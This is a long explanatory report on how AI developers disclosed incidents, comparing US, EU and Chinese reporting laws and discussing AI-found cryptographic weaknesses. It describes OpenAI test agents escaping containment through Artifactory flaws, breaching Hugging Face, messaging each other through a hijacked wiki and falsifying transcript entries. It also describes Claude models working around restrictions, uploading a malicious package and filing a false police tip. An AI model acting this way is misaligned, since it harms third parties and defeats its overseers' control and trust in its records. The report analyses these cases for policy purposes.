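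It is harder to decide whether OpenAI should identify the unnamed services. OpenAI calls one of them only "Organization 1" and says the agents used a single customer's account there without compromising the company's systems. The confusion over Modal shows how easily a company in this position can suffer for something it didn't do. If OpenAI has told the account's owner, other customers probably lose little by not knowing the company's name.

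The limit on raw reasoning is harder to justify. The investigators included over 100 excerpts in their private report to OpenAI, but they could publish only 30 word for word and had to paraphrase or drop the rest. AI companies have a commercial reason to hide raw reasoning, because rivals could train their own models on it, but 100 short passages are too few to train a competitive model. If a passage revealed a detail about training, OpenAI could have removed that detail, as it did with a few words elsewhere in the report.

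One passage suggests that the limit had little to do with the excerpts' content. METR paraphrases an agent that considers studying the repair of some bugs to help another agent. OpenAI's summary, published the same day, almost certainly quotes the same passage verbatim. METR's version ends by saying that the work might free other agents' time and help them find a generally useful approach. The original wording is only that the "collective may yield generic route if someone frees time". The paraphrase is a reasonable guess, but it is much clearer than the original, and readers would normally have no way to know that.

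The intellectual-property redactions guarded against what Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard. OpenAI was fairly open about material that could help attackers, describing the break-in in considerable detail in its technical report. That was defensible because fixes for the main flaws were available by then, although some organisations may not have installed them.

METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. This statement is more credible than a company's own assurance because the investigators saw the removed material, but it covers only the questions they were allowed to ask.

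### The flaws in JFrog's software

OpenAI's dealings with JFrog were much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. JFrog's Artifactory stores software packages and delivers them to other computers, and OpenAI ran its own copy. After the outage in early July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. They reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, a day after they opened an incident, and blocked the vulnerable route. The agents then used different flaws in Artifactory to get out again, and OpenAI reported those as well.

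Reporting the first flaw within a day was exemplary. But OpenAI seems to have treated the episode mainly as a software bug, when it also had to correct a flaw in the AI agents, which kept looking for ways out. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response didn't understand the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had noticed it in May.

By 27 July JFrog had released fixes for all its customers. JFrog said in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it had already protected customers on its cloud service, and it told those running their own copies to upgrade. Customers running their own copies remain exposed until they upgrade. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counted eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

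If the 6 July flaw was among them, JFrog took at most three weeks, less than half of CERT/CC's 45-day default. Outsiders couldn't confirm this at the time. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that neither company had said whether the agents had used the published flaws, and that OpenAI mentioned one zero-day while JFrog mentioned several. OpenAI's August report settled part of this by describing several flaws and giving the CVE number of one.

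JFrog concluded that vendors must fix bugs faster and praised its own speed, an account that obviously serves its interests. Still, the established routine worked in this part of the incident.

### Whether to publish the transcripts

OpenAI did not publish full transcripts with either report on 26 August. There are good reasons not to release them unedited. The transcripts contain credentials that agents took from Hugging Face and data from private accounts, so publishing them could harm the victim again. They also record attempts on other services that may still be vulnerable. Removing this material from over a thousand very long documents would take a lot of work, and an AI model doing it would miss some of it.

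Publishing one transcript, as Schulman asked, would be easier but could mislead. Some agents refused to take part and others coordinated the attack, so OpenAI could support almost any account of the incident through its choice of transcript. Outsiders should choose the transcripts instead, preferably at random. With a random sample of 100 agents, they could estimate the share that raised an ethical objection to within about 10 percentage points.

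A second outside team could also read the complete set in confidence, using a different company's model if OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI would give up some secrecy, but the second reading would show whether METR's conclusions depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the records. For the public, OpenAI could start by publishing the 70 or more excerpts that METR had to paraphrase or leave out, because the investigators had already chosen them and OpenAI's staff had already reviewed them.

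## What the law requires to be reported, and to whom

OpenAI could decide how much to reveal about the Hugging Face breach because few laws required it to reveal anything. Several governments now make AI developers or software makers report some incidents and flaws. Most of these reports go privately to a government office, so a company can obey the law without telling the victim or the public.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must the company tell those affected? | What the public gets |
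|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State emergency office | No | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | State office for AI | No | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office | No | Nothing automatic |
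| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or severe incident in a product | 24 hours, then more detail | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, affected users | A warning if authorities think it necessary |
| China's 2021 rules | Any vulnerability in a vendor's network product | 2 days | Industry ministry | Yes, users who need the fix | Usually nothing before a fix |

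### California's four categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
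2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

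The first category is oddly narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this category until someone was hurt.

The report can be very short. It gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, which is a small sum for OpenAI or Anthropic.

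Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't mention passing them to a company that an AI agent has broken into. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even lawmakers' copies may be redacted, CalMatters (2025) reported.

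The legislature made these reports secret because releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason during an incident but a poor one two years later, and the law doesn't say when the secrecy ends.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the first yearly summary by 1 January 2027. The emergency office must anonymise and aggregate the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Very few companies train frontier models, so a summary of one or two incidents will probably either identify the company or omit nearly everything worth knowing. A CERT/CC advisory, by contrast, names the product and explains the cause.

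### Whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face breach

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI applied the four categories to the breach shortly after OpenAI admitted responsibility. They point out that the first three require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. Only the fourth could apply, and it has several conditions that must all be met.

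One legal condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that some agents falsified entries in their transcripts, which makes the evidence for deception a little stronger.

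The incident must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to see whether its models could hack in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

They consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. Several hundred agents joining an unauthorised attack is at least some evidence that a worse one is possible. A court could plausibly decide either way, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had to decide first, within 15 days.

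Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that officials want reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or an incident points to greater danger, but the law requires a developer to report only if the answer is already yes. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a security failure. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, since these are often more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

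A lower reporting threshold would bring in more reports than a small state office could read. It might also discourage companies from looking for problems they would then have to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less urgent events in periodic, anonymised reports. They also suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. This seems sensible for minor incidents. They want officials to have the power to investigate serious ones.

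Even if SB 53 clearly covered the breach, the public would have learned less from the mandatory report than from OpenAI's voluntary ones. A short and plain statement to the emergency office need not mention the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June, and nobody could have obtained it through a records request.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, so it would raise the same doubts about a breach like this one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

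The main improvement is the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after deciding that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so. The reasonable-belief condition matters because a company would otherwise have an incentive to delay deciding. Penalties are also higher for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million for each later violation, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. But New York keeps the reports from the public too, and this section still doesn't require a developer to notify a company attacked by its model.

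### The EU AI Act

The EU asks for much more detail. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach.

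The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice does. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, explains that the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. The text of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 19 July, when its internal alert came, its report was due by 24 July under the code's five-day limit. California's fifteen-day period would have ended on 3 August.

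The first report names the victim and describes the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any related near misses. OpenAI's missed warnings would presumably belong there. The code also tells developers to search police reports, news stories and social media for incidents they may have overlooked.

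The AI Office may receive most of what outside experts want to know, but the code doesn't require the developer to send any of it to the victim or publish it.

#### Whether the Act applied to the breach

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

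The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, which supports the case for reporting. But only about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. If the exemption depends on a model's release, a developer could have a duty to report only the actions of that 5%. An identical attack by the unreleased research model alone might be exempt, which makes little sense from the victim's point of view.

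The Act's definition of a serious incident is another difficulty because it lists harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but doesn't specifically list hacking. The code of practice does, which makes the reporting duty clearer for companies that signed it.

#### What OpenAI left unreported

OpenAI seems to have interpreted the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had not formally reported that its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers revealed this and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation.

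The AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident by then and was in contact with OpenAI. But outsiders had exposed it four months after it happened, which is roughly what mandatory reporting should prevent.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv said the company hadn't. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* said a Commission spokesman had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report but wouldn't say when. A late report could explain the difference, but the public can't check because the reports are confidential. The Commission could publish each filing date without helping any attacker.

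In October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, so the companies may yet challenge the office's authority.

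#### High-risk systems

The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions. Before telling the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A similar rule would have been useful at OpenAI, where METR couldn't run the main model because the company had shut it down.

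On a literal reading, the reporting duty in Article 73 began on 2 August 2026, but it will have little to apply to until the rules for deciding what counts as high-risk take effect. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain those rules, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

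### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary software and connected devices, including products that AI agents break into. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, over a year before most of its other obligations. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

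The manufacturer files its report through a single platform to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. It may delay doing so on security grounds for as long as strictly necessary, for instance while the finder and the vendor are still coordinating disclosure. In exceptional cases, even ENISA initially gets only general information. The manufacturer can request this if, for example, sharing the details further would create an imminent high risk.

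This is a fairly good way to handle an information hazard, because officials learn that a problem exists while fewer people learn how to exploit it. But governments could still misuse the information. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts warned that an early draft would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies might use and thieves might steal. The power to delay limits the number of copies, but the first government still receives one.

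Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do to protect themselves. If a manufacturer takes too long, the national team can tell the users instead. None of the AI laws in the table gives victims of an incident a comparable right to be told.

The Act doesn't require reports of every serious bug. Most of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic found with Mythos Preview fall outside the reporting duty, since nobody is known to have exploited them.

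It is also unclear how the Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability applies to AI agents. The definition requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and the Act's preamble exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. OpenAI's agents exploited Artifactory during a test, but OpenAI didn't want them to. If the episode had happened two months later, JFrog would have had to decide whether a model trying to get a better test score is a malicious actor. Treating it as one would be safest for users, because the flaw is equally dangerous whatever the agent's motive.

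### China's 2021 rules

China requires vendors to report flaws much earlier. Under rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, a vendor must report a vulnerability in its network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if there is no sign of an attack. The state will often know about a flaw before a fix exists. Independent researchers don't have the same duty, but the rules encourage them to report.

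The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing details of a flaw before the vendor has a fix. A researcher who thinks earlier publication is necessary must first assess it with the vendor and report to the authorities. The rules forbid anyone to publish tools for exploiting a flaw, or to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor.

Some of China's rules resemble coordinated disclosure, but a researcher who violates them may be breaking the law, whereas a CERT/CC embargo is only a promise. The exception for foreign vendors allows a Chinese researcher to tell Apple about an iPhone bug, but it doesn't cover foreign coordinators such as CERT/CC.

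The Log4Shell flaw of 2021 tested the rules almost immediately. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found it and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software, as researchers normally do. The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't reported the flaw to it promptly. Other Chinese companies presumably concluded that they should report flaws to the ministry promptly.

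The evidence that reports can reach China's spies is good, but the evidence about what the spies do with them is weaker. In *Sleight of Hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how the government's vulnerability databases share reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft noted in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that Chinese state groups had been using more zero-days. It thought the new rules were a likely reason.

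The timing fits, but these groups might also have hired better researchers, or defenders might have become better at noticing attacks. Neither report connects a particular company's filing to a particular attack. State hackers still probably used some of the reported flaws, because an intelligence agency that learns of vulnerabilities before they are patched has a strong reason to use them. Gold Eagle raises a similar suspicion about the NSA.

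### Anthropic's late notices

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show gaps in these laws. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company revealed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) admitted the break-ins and also assessed the models' behavior. It judged that the models had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and reported no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Such explanations help other developers, who could make the same configuration mistake.

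In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A developer can directly notify a company whose server its model has entered, but it can't reach everyone who might have downloaded a package. Those people depend on the repository's operator or a public warning.

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it was more concerned about the cause than the damage.

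One of these actions was a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so it may have wasted little time. But the police didn't hear from Anthropic for about two months, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

The police had a point, because a detective who took the tip seriously could have spent those two months investigating an innocent person. Anthropic could not judge the impact alone, because only the police knew what they had done with the tip.

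SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Nobody was hurt, and the law's fourth category of incident covers deception of the developer, whereas this tip could have deceived only the police. Data breach laws probably didn't require one either, since they usually cover stolen personal information and Claude had added false information.

A shorter deadline might not have helped. The two months included the time before Anthropic noticed the tip, and the deadlines in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code all start when the company discovers or learns of the incident. A developer that doesn't check what its agents do can therefore report an incident very late and still comply. To help in a case like this, the law would have to require adequate monitoring as well as prompt reports, and require the developer to tell the affected party directly. The EU's code partly covers monitoring by directing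 developers to look for incidents, but it doesn't require them to tell the affected party.

### Bills before Congress

Federal law still does not require AI developers in general to report such incidents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before members of Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reporting duties should survive if one of the proposals passes.

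The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would change the flow of information most. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see an incident without waiting for the company to classify it. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May could have asked why agents were reaching the internet. How much this would help a company like Hugging Face would depend on whether the evaluator could warn it.

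The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This gives developers more reason to prevent break-ins, but also to keep quiet about one that nobody else has noticed. Liability would work better alongside a firm duty to notify victims, with a penalty for silence larger than the likely damages. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it passed immediately, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

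Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that requirement wouldn't by itself catch an accident during internal testing. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

California and New York can each let a developer comply with the state's reporting rules by meeting a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California might not get one. Because the state standards are so low, a federal rule could qualify as equivalent without covering the Hugging Face breach or the false tip in Philadelphia.

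## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

None of the American or European reporting rules clearly applies when a company discovers a weakness in a widely used cipher, because nobody has attacked anything yet. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide, in consultation with the US government, what to do with such discoveries. On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematics behind the encryption that is due to replace today's. Two days later, US agencies revealed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in encryption that people already use, but the agencies didn't say which encryption.

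### What Anthropic found about lattices

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a network that anyone might be watching. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve. In RSA, the problem is splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a problem about points on a curve and needs much shorter keys than RSA. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard even for such a machine.

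NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. The hard problem is roughly to find the grid point closest to some other point. The standards use structured lattices, which repeat an algebraic pattern. This pattern makes the standards more efficient but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

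An unreleased version of Claude found a way for a quantum computer to exploit it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results. The assessment describes the attack as "quasi-polynomial", meaning that the computation it needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as the structured blocks in the lattice get bigger.

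Two simplified formulas show the difference. If an attack takes 2^n steps, doubling the block size n from 256 to 512 squares the work, from 2^256 to 2^512. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same change raises the work only from 2^64 to 2^81. The real formula is roughly like the second, but its exponent also includes a multiplier that depends on the number of blocks, and the total work is enormous at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks would be faster, though still far too slow to be practical. The standards also keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security, so they avoid the larger values of n at which the new attack gains most.

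CIRG calls an attack on this scale "galactic". Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the group, said it would need something like a computer much larger than the observable universe (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*). Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits reached the same practical conclusion, that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography (*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026).

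The result still matters because it uses ideas that specialists had missed. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the real standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. It also advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and design systems so they can replace any one scheme quickly.

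Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence in favor of unstructured lattices, and asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put in. This is a good idea, because defenders learn something about what they can trust from a failed attack, while attackers save a little time at most.

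### The reviewers

Before publishing the results, Anthropic showed them to several cryptographers on 16 November and to the US government. The two-week delay was shorter than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, but nobody had anything to fix.

Some of those cryptographers then joined CIRG, whose members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. Members serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people it affects and prepare for the next one.

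The group isn't fully independent. Steve Weis, who announced it, works at Anthropic, although he said it was not an Anthropic group. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, another member, co-led the team behind two of NIST's algorithms, so he helped judge an attack on the mathematics behind his own work. Such ties are probably unavoidable, because most people who understand attacks on lattices also build cryptography with them. They also matter less when the papers are public, since anyone who distrusts CIRG can check the work. The members used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need, but these are so far out of reach that even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion.

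The launch was clumsy. The news site CyberScoop reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) that the group promised a "forthcoming" statement on its website on a weekend when social media was already full of speculation about broken encryption. Weis had to explain that his post was not a hint. The group also didn't say on its website how it chooses what to review, how it publishes its findings or whether it has any formal authority.

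Anthropic had already published two attacks on cryptography in July, both found mostly by Mythos Preview itself. One was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was on a reduced version of the standard cipher AES. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the full AES was unaffected, so Anthropic could say that no production software would have to change.

### A week of warnings

The findings that the companies withheld reached the public in pieces:

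| Date | Who spoke | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | Speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography; the discoveries add to a "significant threat" |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies | They support the government's call to switch as soon as possible |
| 3 December | NIST | It remains confident in its post-quantum standards; organisations should speed up the switch |
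| 3 December | Britain's NCSC | The discovery is new and valid, but not an immediate threat |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their unreleased models found the weaknesses |

*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists the eight companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their support doesn't show that all eight knew what the weaknesses were.

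The NSA signed both government statements on 2 December. In its own press release, the NSA (2026) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch, while in the joint statement it and the two other offices reassured everyone else. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

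They may both be right. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2^128 steps, and somebody finds one that takes 2^100. A cryptographer might well call the cipher broken, because the new attack is about 270 million times faster. But a machine that does a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. If someone later cuts the work to 2^80 steps, the same machine will need two weeks. The 2^100 attack would therefore pose no immediate danger, but it would be a strong reason to stop using the cipher. The real figures for the withheld attacks are secret.

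NIST (2026) added to the confusion by expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, which appears to mean the published lattice papers. It named no algorithm and didn't seem to address the private findings. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that reporters couldn't tell on 2 December whether the warning was about the lattice results or something else. Anyone who assumed it was about lattices could have mistakenly put off the switch to post-quantum cryptography, when the warning was about the older systems. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't officially say until 5 December that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

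The British confirmation was clearer. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid", and the agency said it concerned other algorithms now in use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed the NCSC. A second government's opinion adds some support, but the public doesn't know whether British experts tested the attack themselves or relied on what the NSA showed them.

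In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, the two companies said they had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", reported them promptly to the US government, and consulted officials closely about "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies promised to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of waiting several years, and to finish moving the critical ones sooner.

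The two companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the algorithms. They also didn't say how many weaknesses there were, how much an attack would cost, or whether both had found the same weakness. The last omission matters because if both independently found the same weakness within a few months, a third company could easily find it too. If they found different ones, the statement is weaker evidence of rediscovery, but more encryption is vulnerable.

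Officials coordinated their messages with the companies' statement. The White House shared it on X with a statement from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. An unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that "bank accounts are not being drained." As of 6 December, the affected algorithms were still officially secret. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), published that day, CyberScoop took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

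### Mathematics has no patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on a vendor being able to repair the product. A weakness in a cipher's mathematics affects every program that uses the cipher, even programs without bugs. All of them have to switch to a new cipher, which both ends of every connection must support.

Moving to post-quantum cryptography takes years. President Trump's executive order in June set deadlines of 2030 for moving the most important systems to post-quantum key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures, and gave agencies until 2035 to finish everything. The US and Britain both aim to upgrade by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). An embargo that lasted until everyone was safe would therefore take at least four years, and thousands of engineers would have to do urgent work without being told why.

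Some equipment can't switch. Many devices check a digital signature before they install new firmware, the software built into the hardware. If the method of checking is fixed in the chip, the owner may have to replace the device. Until then, an attacker who could forge the signature could install malicious firmware. The NSA told government buyers to demand quantum-resistant signatures in new equipment now, because adding them after purchase may be difficult or impossible.

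Secrecy also protects encrypted data less well than it protects software. Attackers can't exploit a software bug they don't know about, but eavesdroppers can record encrypted traffic before they know how to break the cipher, then decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already recording traffic for this purpose. For example, a clinic might use an affected cipher to send a patient's genetic data to a laboratory in December 2026, and a foreign intelligence service might store a copy. If the attack becomes practical in 2032, the service can read that copy even if the clinic switched ciphers in 2031. The longer organisations keep using the old cipher, the more data eavesdroppers can collect to read later.

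The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Newsweek that the danger is greatest for data that has to stay secret for a long time. Logging in to a website is different, because learning to forge today's signatures in 2032 is useless if nobody still accepts them. Meeting that condition takes more than adding a new signature scheme, since a bank that still trusts one old key remains open to forgery through it.

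These are strong reasons to warn people early, but weaker reasons to tell them how the attack works. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography whichever older cipher is at fault, so most organisations can start without knowing which one it is. Those that can't move soon have a harder problem, because they need to know which of the older ciphers is safe to use in the meantime.

### How the NSA's advice leaked

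That question is hard to answer without giving something away. The NSA's technical advisory told operators to list the algorithms they use and to look particularly for any missing from both of its approved lists, CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0. Its examples included elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum cryptography, the advisory accepted P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap.

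Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, published an interpretation the same day. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256 and Curve25519, which between them protect a large share of the internet's connections. He gave several reasons:

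- The advisory flagged these curves but not RSA.
- It also flagged pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about the same size.
- The news came from AI companies, and the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones.
- The NSA accepted a hybrid of old and new key exchange, which it had previously discouraged, apparently because the hybrid is the most widely available option and the agency is in a hurry.

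This is clever, but it is a guess. Matishak and Martin pointed out that the guidance doesn't say anyone has broken or weakened the flagged algorithms, none of which the NSA had approved for national security systems. P-256 has been missing from the NSA's list since 2015. The agency could have produced much the same examples by copying its existing policy, without knowing of any secret weakness.

One detail does favour Valsorda. The advisory allows even 2,048-bit RSA in certain cases, to support old equipment. By the usual estimates P-256 is harder to break, so it would be a little strange to flag it while allowing RSA of that size. But the whole explanation may be that some old equipment supports only RSA.

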